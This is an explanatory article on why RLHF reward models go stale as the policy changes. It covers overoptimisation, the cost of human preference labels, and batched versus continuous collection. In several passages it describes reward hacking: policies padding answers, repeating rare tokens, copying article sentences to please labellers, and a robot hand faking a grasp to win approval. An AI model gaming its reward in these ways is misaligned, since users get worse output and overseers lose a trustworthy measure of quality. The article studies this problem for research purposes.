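# New human preference data or reused policy samples for reward models: cost, feasibility and limits

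## How reward models are trained and why they become out of date

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The scores replace human judgements at this stage because people could not read every response that training produces. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for most later work, and RLHF remains one of the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

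A reward model is trained on people's comparisons of responses from an early version of the language model. It becomes out of date as training changes the language model, because it then has to score responses unlike those in its training data. A developer who notices this can pay people to compare newer responses, or can try to get more out of the old comparisons and the responses that the language model produces anyway, which is cheaper if it works.

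### From comparisons to a trained policy

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a general term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here, each action is a whole response to a prompt. Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This model then generates two responses to each of many prompts, and a person marks the better one. Each response is a sample, the person's mark is a label, and the two samples with their label form a comparison.

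The reward model is usually a copy of the supervised model with one extra layer that outputs a number. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

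Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Only the gap counts: scores of 2.4 and 1.4 make the same prediction as 12.4 and 11.4. Training adjusts the reward model to make the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

as small as possible on average, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. With a gap of 1 in the right direction the loss is 0.31; with the same gap in the wrong direction it is 1.31. So a label bears directly only on the difference between two particular responses. For everything else the score is an extrapolation.

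In the last step, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers penalise the policy for moving away from the supervised model, so it is trained to maximise the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one policy's response probabilities have moved from another's. For example, generating 1,000 responses and keeping the one with the highest score gives a KL divergence of about 6 nats from the original policy.

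The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact policy that maximises this objective. This policy multiplies the supervised model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses a default of $\beta = 0.05$, at which a score advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a response by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Training may stop long before it reaches that optimum, but it pushes the policy in that direction just as strongly when the score advantage is a mistake.

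### What happens when the policy moves

Suppose the prompts are household questions, and the supervised model answers them in 20 to 80 words. Within that range people mostly prefer the longer answer, because the short ones leave out a step. A reward model trained on these comparisons may learn a simple rule, such as one extra point for every 40 words. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards longer answers, and soon it produces 300 words on how to descale a kettle. This padded answer scores 4.5 points more than a complete answer of 120 words, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 99% of the time, but most people would choose the shorter one. The labels were all correct, but the reward model makes this error because its training samples included no answers longer than 80 words.

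Distribution shift is the name for this growing difference between the responses a reward model trained on and the responses it now has to score. It can lead to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The kettle is invented, but the problem with length is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, observed policies in the InstructGPT setting that gave very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, cite an average length of 278 for a supervised model's outputs and 637 after PPO. (They give the first figure in characters and the second in tokens, presumably a slip.)

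Overoptimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, but Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes them. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets better at earning reward on both new and old prompts, but the reward no longer tracks what people want. Besides padding, Lambert's examples of overoptimisation include policies that repeat rare tokens because the reward model happens to score them highly.

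Lambert also describes an Anthropic experiment from 2022 that shows the effect with human labels. The researchers split a set of comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and ran reinforcement learning against one of the models. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the other model's scores rose too. After that, further gains on the first model did not carry over to the second.

### Simulated labellers

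To see when training against a reward model starts to lower a policy's true quality, researchers need to judge the policy at many points during training. With human judges, that takes more labels than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of samples, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained much smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, optimised policies against the small models, and scored the policies with the gold model. The small models' errors in predicting the gold model's preferences stand in for a reward model's errors in predicting human preferences.

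Most experiments on out-of-date reward models now use some version of this method. Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, and in one experiment they used GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, to supply the labels and the final verdicts. Lang and colleagues used prompted language models as annotators but also ran a version with human annotators.

The method cannot test whether labels capture what people want. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier robotics experiment in which a hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, because that was enough to win approval. This failure cannot occur in the simulation, because there is no intention behind a gold model's labels that they could fail to capture. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, which would make it too easy for a small model to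 imitate a gold model.

Lang and colleagues list win rates against an older OpenAI model from both simulated and human judges, which give some evidence of how far the two differ. Simulated judges preferred ChatGPT's answer in 61.4% of cases and that of a 7-billion-parameter PPO model in 46.8%. Human judges reversed the order, with 52.9% for ChatGPT and 55.1% for the PPO model. Training may explain part of the reversal, since the PPO model in the human test had learned from human labels and the one in the simulated test from simulated labels, but it cannot explain the 8.5-point drop in ChatGPT's win rate. Simulated results are decent evidence of how a reward model drifts from its source of labels, but weaker evidence of how satisfied people would be with the outcome.

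### How far the scores hold

With a gold model to hand, Gao and colleagues could fit a curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one. Under reinforcement learning, true quality follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Quality rises at first, peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$, and then declines. Larger reward models have a smaller $b$ and so a later peak. More comparisons help as well, though below about 2,000 of them the reward models did little better than chance.

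Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with two kinds of error. If the scores contained only well-behaved noise, optimisation would partly select responses that scored too high by chance, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but would keep rising. They expect that the decline comes mainly from distribution shift. Updating the reward model addresses that shift but does not reduce ordinary noise.

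*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that, in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, performance grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Past a certain divergence, more optimisation therefore gains nothing without more comparisons. This limit rises slowly, since going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises $\log M$ only from 9.2 to 11.5.

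Ackermann and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons may not keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes, if all the comparisons are between the supervised model's responses. A reward model has limited capacity, and training fits it most closely where the data are dense. The parameters that best fit the supervised model's responses generally differ from those that best fit the current policy's, and more comparisons of the supervised model's responses only bring training closer to the first set. The paper illustrates this with a toy task in which the policy picks a point in a square and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The network ranked the initial policy's choices well, but its accuracy dropped as the policy moved, and the true reward improved for a while and then got worse. The proof assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly,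 which is true of all current reward models. With enough data, a model that could do so would not need updating.

The KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimisation, but researchers disagree about how much it helps. In Gao and colleagues' runs, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the run early would have done. Lambert holds that a stronger penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that their finding may be sensitive to training settings, so the question is open. On either view, the penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the reward model.

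Lambert goes further and calls overoptimisation unavoidable in RLHF, since the reward is only a learned approximation. However, learned rewards do not always decay. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports runs that used a language model judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Across 25,600 samples per run from a changing policy, the gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the accuracy. These tasks had an answer key, so the standard for correctness stayed the same when the kind of answer changed. It is harder to predict whether people will like a new style of answer from their opinion of the old one.

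### Samples, labels and the choice of remedy

Once the policy has changed, new samples are easy to get, but human labels for them are scarce. Sampling takes some computation, and reinforcement learning generates samples anyway. Lang and colleagues had 10,000 labelled comparisons. They also drew ten responses from the trained policy for each of another 20,000 unlabelled prompts, giving them 200,000 responses that no person had judged.

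Writers often say that preference data should be "on-policy", a term with two senses. In reinforcement learning, data are on-policy only if the most recent version of the policy generated them, so a comparison of the supervised model's responses is no longer on-policy after the first update. Lambert explains that practitioners use the term more loosely for preference data, to mean that the responses come from the current family of models, for instance from the previous checkpoint. Data from any other source, such as a public collection of other models' output, are off-policy. Lambert regards on-policy data in this looser sense as important but admits that the need for it is not well documented.

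The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons by drawing pairs of samples from the current policy, having people label them, and retraining the reward model. Chen and colleagues call RLHF online when it collects preferences this way during training, and offline when it uses a fixed set. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes repeated rounds of feedback, reward modelling and optimisation as normal practice. Each round takes time and money.

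Reweighting keeps the old human-labelled comparisons but gives more weight to those whose responses the current policy would be relatively likely to produce. It requires no new samples or labels, but the old data must contain responses of roughly the kind the current policy produces. For example, if all the old answers are under 80 words, reweighting them can't show how people would judge a 300-word answer.

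Self-labelling takes new samples from the current policy and has the reward model or the policy itself label them. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), for example, uses the policy's own samples to improve a reward model. The training data now includes the 300-word answers, but a machine judges them. If the labels come directly from the out-of-date reward model, the padded kettle answer is again labelled as better, with 99% confidence, and that error becomes training data. A self-labelling method therefore needs another source of information, such as agreement among many samples for the same prompt.

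People use the phrase "reusing on-policy samples" to mean either reweighting comparisons that were on-policy when people labelled them or self-labelling responses that are on-policy now. Reweighting relies on old responses being similar enough to new ones, while self-labelling relies on machine judgements being right about responses that no person has seen, so success with one method is not evidence that the other works.

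## What a human comparison costs

As of 2026, one human preference costs about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, according to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook. Another chapter, *Preference Data*, treats a contract worth about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones. AI companies and their data vendors seldom publish what they pay, so most other figures come from researchers' own accounts and job advertisements. These figures suggest that the price depends mainly on how long a comparison takes and who makes it.

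### Prices and pay

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) prices human labels at $1.30 each. The figure is based on a 2022 project that paid its crowdworkers $60,000 or more for 39,000 to 45,000 samples, or roughly $1.30 to $1.55 per sample. It covers only the workers' pay, at 2022 rates.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The annotators relabelled pairs that were already public, so nobody had to write new prompts, and some of the annotators were the researchers themselves, working unpaid. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. If the 5-minute pairs cost $0.70, the pay was $8.40 an hour. Simpler judgements cost less. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) puts the cost of checking a short TikTok comment for hate speech at about 8 cents, but that task doesn't require comparing two texts.

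Specialists cost far more. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, claimed an average rate of $86 an hour in January 2026, with postings from $10 for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. By September the average was $111 and Mercor's daily payments to experts had risen from about $2 million to over $4 million, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Mercor's chief executive said that AI companies wanted three to four times as many experts as it could supply. These averages do not fit well with Lambert's description of the cost of human labour as roughly constant, although a shift towards better-paid professions could also have raised them. At the top of the market, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour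 to Train Models* (2026).

Hourly pay turns into a price per comparison once the time is known. At five minutes each, the wage cost would be:

| Worker | Hourly pay | Pay for one five-minute comparison | Source of the hourly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker on simple tasks | $12 to $25 | $1.00 to $2.08 | Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | $2.58 | Dagens PS |
| Average Mercor expert | $111 | $9.25 | Dagens PS |
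| Lawyer at the highest advertised rate | $400 | $33.33 | PYMNTS |

Lambert's range of $1 to $10 is therefore about what five minutes of work costs, from an ordinary crowdworker at the low end to a typical expert at the high end. The expert rates are a rough guide, though. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job advertisements, put the median for mathematics and science work open to US residents at $90 an hour in early December 2026. It also found that the best-paying platform typically offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Experts are also paid for work other than comparisons. Some write scoring guides that developers use to teach and evaluate models, as Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes, and others write problems hard enough to make a model fail.

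### Where the money goes

The policy generates the responses for almost nothing, but someone has to supply the prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, avoided this expense by taking prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations. In Anthropic's early work, annotators chatted with the model and chose between two replies, so one wage paid for both writing and judging. Lambert relays a question from John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the overoptimisation curves above, about whether the same person should do both. People may favour replies that agree with what they wrote. A developer who separates the two jobs has to pay two people and can no longer easily collect judgements during a live conversation.

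Reading probably takes up most of an annotator's time. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the conversation before the final reply averages 2,638 characters and each of the two responses averages 1,695. That makes about 6,000 characters, or 1,000 words, which takes around four minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The total in the previous edition of the dataset was about 3,700 characters, so the amount of reading grew by over 60%. Reinforcement learning often makes answers longer, as in the kettle example, so new comparisons can take longer to read than the original ones.

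Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference had to justify each preference in a sentence or two. Their full task also included rating both responses on five scales and explaining each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

Older estimates look low partly because the texts were short. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the cost of a human label at $0.67, based on Google Cloud's list price for classification work rather than on actual payments. The list price was about $0.11 per 50 words, applied to a Reddit post and two summaries totaling 304 words. The estimate leaves out annotator training and the higher pay of experts. At the same rate per word, an average comparison in HelpSteer3-Preference would cost about $2.20.

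Many developers pay several people to label the same comparison. Wang and colleagues used three to five people for each one. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a price of ¥6.3 per pair for three annotators, or ¥2.1 per label, which was about $0.30 at the time.

Quality control for the original HelpSteer dataset began before labeling, with a training course and trial assignments that annotators had to pass before they could join. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to evaluate model responses. In Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors doing this.

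Managing the work adds to the cost. Buyers and vendors have to agree on long instructions that cover corner cases, and Lambert reports that some vendors delivered the promised data only after customers threatened legal or financial action. The TikTok project, one of the few to itemise its costs, spent about £312 on human labels: £162 on the main labelling session, £72 on a test and a pilot, and £78 on the recruitment platform's fee, which was equal to a third of the workers' pay.

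Developers pay for some labels that they never use to train a reward model. Wang and colleagues removed any comparison for which even one annotator found neither response valid. For the rest, they kept the three labels that agreed most closely, and dropped the comparison if those still differed by more than two points on the preference scale. They published comparisons that averaged to a tie but did not train reward models on them. Lambert expects buyers to throw out a larger share of the early batches, while the vendor is still learning what they want, and thinks millions of dollars' worth of data probably never contributes to a final model.

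These items combine into a rough formula for the cost of one usable comparison:

$$C = \frac{p + k\,w\,t\,(1+m)}{u}$$

Here *p* is the cost of the prompt, *k* the number of labels, *w* the hourly wage, *t* the hours per label, *m* the fees and management as a fraction of pay, and *u* the share of comparisons that survive filtering. Suppose the prompts are free and an average AI trainer on $31 an hour spends five minutes on each label, so each label costs $2.58. Three labels per comparison cost $7.75, and a fee of one third of pay raises that to $10.33. If 80% of the comparisons survive filtering, each usable one costs $12.92, five times the price of a single label.

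### A budget for 50,000 comparisons

Developers usually buy comparisons in the tens of thousands. The table shows the cost of 50,000 comparisons at three prices per label, not counting the losses just described.

| Price per label | One label per comparison | Three labels per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| $5 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| $10 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |

At $10 per label, Lambert's $500,000 contract would cover one label for each of the 50,000 comparisons, or three labels each for about 16,700 of them. Collecting three labels for all 50,000 would take 12,500 hours at five minutes per label.

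Few collections are documented well enough to compare with this budget. HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 comparisons, more than four times its predecessor's 9,125. Over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions worked on it. More than half of the comparisons concern science, code or languages other than English, for which the vendors had to find people with relevant degrees, work experience or fluency. Wang and colleagues give no price. At three labels for each published comparison, the dataset required at least 121,000 labels, which would cost about $600,000 at $5 each.

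The Skywork collection is larger and was much cheaper. Liu and colleagues put fewer than 500,000 pairs through full human verification. In a worked example, they assume $0.50 per human label, so $50,000 pays for 100,000 pairs. They suggest spending only half the money on human labels and the rest on machine labelling guided by those labels. The $0.50 is the price of relabelling public pairs, which are mostly other models' responses. A developer with an out-of-date reward model needs labels on the current policy's samples, and should expect to pay at least $0.50 for each.

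Small purchases may achieve nothing. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed roughly 2,000 simulated comparisons to do much better than chance. At current prices, that many human comparisons would cost $2,000 to $20,000 with one label each, and human labels, unlike simulated ones, contain errors. Banerjee and colleagues found a similar threshold when they trained policies on human comparisons without a reward model. At $1.30 each, $1,000 bought 769 comparisons from HelpSteer3, which barely improved the policies, while 10,000 comparisons for $13,000 clearly did.

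In one case, training on a small set of human labels made a model worse. Before training, a Qwen model won 41% of its matches against reference summaries, as judged by another language model. After training on 230 human-labelled comparisons, it won only 20%, and it needed about 6,000 comparisons, at a cost of $7,800, to return to its starting level. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset can damage a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. They also found that one widely used human dataset gave much worse results than another, even after the usual cleaning, so paying for human labels does not guarantee that they will be useful.

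All these sums buy a single round of comparisons, and the policy keeps changing after the labels arrive.

### What disagreement does to the price

A label is worth less when the annotator is unsure. Suppose that one of two responses really is better, that either is equally likely to be the better one, and that an annotator picks it with probability *q*. Information theory measures how much the label reveals, in bits:

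$$I(q) = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

A label carries 1 bit of information if it is always right and none if it is a coin flip. A label that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, so at $1 per label, a bit costs about $1.90. At 70% accuracy, a label carries 0.12 bits and a bit costs about $8.40. At 60%, a label carries 0.03 bits and a bit costs about $34. Close to chance, halving an annotator's margin over 50% accuracy makes each bit about four times as expensive.

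Human accuracy of around 70% is realistic. Two people who are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently will agree on 58% of pairs. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, two of the researchers agreed on 60% of pairs of summaries and 80% of pairs of helpful answers, which would fit accuracies of about 72% and 89% under the same assumptions.

A developer with a fixed budget gets more information from single labels on more pairs than from repeat labels on fewer pairs. If three annotators who are each right 70% of the time label the same pair, their majority vote is right 78% of the time and provides 0.25 bits of information. If they each label a different pair, they provide 0.36 bits in total. Repeat labels are still useful because they reveal careless annotators and pairs that have no clear answer. But if the developer filters out pairs on which annotators disagree, the reward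 model gets no direct evidence about the questions on which people differ and has to extrapolate.

The calculation counts every disagreement as a mistake, but people often disagree because they want different things. Liu and colleagues found many pairs for which even trained annotators could not settle on an answer, because the choice depended on tone, context or how much detail the reader wanted. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, the Bradley–Terry model is meant to predict that split.

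However, close splits are expensive to measure. Telling a 60–40 preference from an even one takes about 194 labels, using a standard statistical test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A 70–30 preference takes 47. At $5 per label, the first costs $970 and the second $235. A reward model needs fewer labels per pair because it learns from many similar pairs at once. But to learn a slight preference for a general feature, such as a shorter introduction, it still needs a comparable number of labels across those pairs.

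### Similar samples and rankings

The best comparisons for updating a reward model come from the current policy, but these are often the hardest to judge because training has made low-scoring responses rare. If the supervised model was equally likely to produce two responses and one scores 0.2 less than the other, the optimal policy under the previous section's KL penalty of 0.05 is about 55 times less likely to produce the lower-scoring one. Two samples from a heavily trained policy will therefore tend to have similar scores. When scores differ by 0.2, people are expected to prefer the higher-scoring response 55% of the time. A label on such a pair provides only 0.007 bits of information, so at $1 per label, each bit costs about $140.

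People may still prefer one of two samples that the reward model scores the same, and finding such cases is the reason for buying labels. But comparing two samples cannot reveal a fault they share. If the policy answers the kettle question twice at 300 words, an annotator can choose the clearer answer, but the label does not show that most people would have preferred 120 words. To learn that, the developer has to pair the long answer with a short one, perhaps from an earlier version of the policy.

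Lambert shows a real case of the problem, in which ChatGPT asked a user to choose the better of two answers with almost the same content. Liu and colleagues found pairs in which both responses asked the user to clarify a vague question and differed only in wording. They discarded pairs when an annotator could not choose between the responses. Wang and colleagues drew the two responses in each pair from different models in a pool of 17. This makes clear differences more likely, but the responses are off-policy for anyone training another model.

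Choosing pairs carefully can make a budget go further. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared several ways of choosing which responses people should judge, and found random pairing inefficient when labels are scarce. Their best method favours the pairs expected to provide the most information, and borrows from Swiss-style chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. The most useful pairs are those where the reward model is unsure which response is better but people are not. Other pairs add little information, either because the model could have predicted the answer or because people cannot tell the responses apart.

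Having each annotator rank several responses to the same prompt can also save money. Ranking *K* responses gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 preference pairs, but the annotator reads the conversation and each response only once. At the lengths in HelpSteer3-Preference, comparing a single pair requires reading about 6,000 characters. Ranking four responses requires reading 9,400 characters and gives six pairs, or about 1,600 characters per pair. Ranking nine gives 36 pairs, at about 500 characters each. *HRLAIF* estimates the human cost of a prompt with nine responses at about ¥150, whereas 36 pairs at its usual price would cost ¥227.

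The extra pairs from a ranking carry less information than pairs labelled separately. Once an annotator has placed A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows and adds no information. Even an error-free ranking of nine responses carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent, error-free labels would carry. An annotator who misreads one of the nine responses may also get all eight of its pairs wrong. Nine long responses are harder to keep in mind than two, so annotators lose some of the saved reading time to rereading.

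## Delay and difficulty in collecting comparisons during training

Collecting new comparisons takes time as well as money. If the policy keeps training while people compare its responses, the labels may apply to responses the policy no longer gives.

### Three schedules

The simplest schedule is to collect all the comparisons before reinforcement learning starts and use one reward model throughout. Training never has to wait for labels, but the reward model is never trained on samples from later policies. With continuous collection, people compare the policy's samples while it trains, and the developer keeps updating the reward model. With batched collection, the developer trains the policy against a fixed reward model for a while, pauses while people compare samples from the new policy, and retrains the reward model before continuing.

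Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tried all three schedules on a 9-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind. Their batched version collected 25,600 comparisons at a time, then retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points on everything collected so far. They note that smaller batches give better results but require more retraining, which takes a lot of compute. Their continuous version avoids this retraining by making a small adjustment to both models after every 64 comparisons. Earlier methods of this kind collapsed partway through training. The continuous version prevents this by adding a small constant to each training signal.

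However, the labeller was a reward model that returned labels immediately. If 64 people each labelled one comparison per update and took five minutes to do it, every update would be delayed by five minutes. Collecting 200,000 comparisons takes 3,125 updates, which would mean about 11 days of round-the-clock labelling.

### Continuous collection with human labellers

OpenAI tried continuous collection with people in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Workers hired through the labelling company Scale AI chose the best of four samples. In each run the policy generated 2 million responses, and a formula set how many labels had to arrive before it could generate the *n*th:

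$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before training and $N$ is the total. The formula schedules three quarters of the remaining labels by the halfway point. Training paused whenever labels ran short. To keep the workers busy, the system always had at least 1,000 queries waiting for an answer.

The researchers trained the reward model from scratch 20 times, once at the start and then at equal intervals in the label count, each time on all the labels collected so far. Because labels came in fastest at the beginning, the updates became less frequent as training went on. If the intervals split the labels into 20 equal parts, the first reward model was used for about 51,000 responses and the last for about 447,000.

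Even these labels were slightly out of date. A run with 60,000 labels, nearly all collected during training, at first needed about one label for every 17 summaries the policy produced. With 1,000 queries waiting, a label could arrive up to 17,000 summaries after the system drew the samples. The policy learned from 512 summaries at a time, so it could go through about 33 rounds of training before the label arrived, and twice as many by the middle of the run.

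Ziegler and colleagues found continuous collection worthwhile for summaries but not for the simpler style tasks, and they reported difficulties with it. The software had to run labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning together, so a bug in any of them stopped everything. Debugging was also hard because the researchers could rarely study one part while the others were running, and they often had to switch to a fixed set of labels to find a fault.

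The researchers' third complaint was that they discovered bad labels too late. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's labels, and the researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished. Scale checked workers by mixing in questions with known answers, but these all used samples from the original model. As the policy changed, the test questions looked less like the real ones, so a worker could in principle recognize them and answer only those carefully.

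A more basic problem was that the hired labellers applied a noticeably different standard from the researchers. Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on about 100 questions for each of two tasks, where random choices among four samples would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. The main text says they agreed with the labellers on only 38% of story continuations and 46% of Reddit summaries. An appendix instead gives those figures as agreement between pairs of labellers, and reports agreement between researchers and labellers as 44% and 38%. In both versions, the researchers agreed with the labellers less often than with one another.

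In news summaries, the policy trained by Ziegler and colleagues copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, possibly because some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers blame continuous collection for their failure to catch this. The demand for speed may have mattered more than continuous collection, since they required the same fast turnaround even when they collected all the labels in advance.

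In one overnight run, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, the kind that labellers rated lowest. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They suggest giving labellers a way to stop a run.

They concluded that batches were the best compromise. A batch can take much longer to come back, which leaves time to check it. Researchers can also work on the reward model and the policy separately, and can still retrain the reward model on all the labels collected so far.

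Newer software makes it easier to run training and labelling side by side, though people still need time to read what they are labelling. *Trinity-RFT* (2025) describes a training system that sends out annotation tasks automatically, sets time limits for answers and continues training while people work.

### Batches in practice

OpenAI's next summarisation project switched to collecting comparisons in batches. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Each comparison was between two summaries, so random answers would agree 50% of the time. The researchers had also begun to train the labellers, answer their questions in a shared chat room and give them regular feedback, so batches alone can't explain the agreement. The work took thousands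 of labeller hours and much of the researchers' own time.

Anthropic updated the models for its 2022 assistant about once a week. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) first collected about 140,000 comparisons from models trained without reinforcement learning. They then spent about five weeks collecting 22,000 more from a series of RLHF policies, roughly 4,400 a week. For each update, they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. They worried that reinforcement learning would make the responses too similar to be worth comparing, so they gave annotators several versions of the policy at once.

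Anthropic's annotators judged replies during live conversations. This removes the delay between sampling and labelling, leaving only the wait for the next reward model, but the developer has to keep the models running for the annotators. Some of Anthropic's models were slow to reply, and the company raised annotators' pay to compensate.

These projects use the word "online" inconsistently. Bai and colleagues call their weekly batches online, while Stiennon and colleagues describe alternating between batches and retraining as offline.

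Meta collected far more data for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta added annotators and the existing ones became faster. The total was about 1.4 million, but only a fifth came in the first seven weeks. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions over this period, about one for every three batches. Meta considered it necessary to collect new comparisons of the latest model's responses before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar kinds of responses.

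The work also became harder. The average comparison, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens, partly because Meta asked for longer conversations. Annotators increasingly said that the two responses were about equally good or that they were unsure, because the models writing the responses had improved.

Meta again collected comparisons in batches for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new human preferences. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available. It used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model.

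### Buying labels from a vendor

Most developers who want human labels have to arrange them well ahead. Lambert writes that vendors cannot organise enough annotators for everyone and give priority to customers with large budgets or famous names. A new company may struggle to get data quickly. For mathematics and code, customers have to book weeks in advance. A developer who decides halfway through a project to sample from a later policy instead may not be able to move the booking, because the vendor has already assigned its annotators elsewhere.

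A typical contract lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The first weeks are spent mostly on calibrating the instructions, so customers discard more of the early batches. They hope the data will visibly improve the model by week four or five, which leaves a week or two to benefit from the improved process.

A developer that buys comparisons needs its training system ready before the first delivery. Otherwise, it can't quickly tell the vendor what is wrong with the data, and the comparisons go stale while engineers prepare to use them. Lambert describes teams that reach the last weeks of a contract without any clear improvement and must keep paying for comparisons of responses from a model they do not trust.

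### How far a policy moves in a week

A worked example shows how much a policy can change before its labels arrive. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for their largest policy, which would take five days on 64 GPUs. Suppose such a run moves the policy 36 nats of KL divergence from its starting point, a moderate distance given that Bai and colleagues usually stayed below 100. Bai and colleagues also found that for much of training the reward score rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. If the score rises steadily, the square root grows by 1.2 a day. The developer sends out samples from the starting policy on day 0, and the vendor delivers the labels a week later, two days after the run ends.

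| Day | KL divergence from the policy that people are judging | State of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 nats | Developer sends samples to the vendor |
| 1 | 1.4 nats | Annotators are working |
| 3 | 13 nats | Annotators are working |
| 5 | 36 nats; training ends | Annotators are working |
| 7 | 36 nats | Vendor delivers the labels |
| 8 | 36 nats | Developer has a new reward model |

Training finishes two days before the labels arrive. At a KL divergence of 36 nats from the starting policy, the final policy is typically about $e^{36}$, or 4 quadrillion, times as likely to give one of its responses as the starting policy was. In a 300-token response, this makes each token 13% more likely on average. The starting policy would almost never have produced that exact response, so the labels provide little direct evidence of how people would judge it. They can still help to train a reward model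 for the next run.

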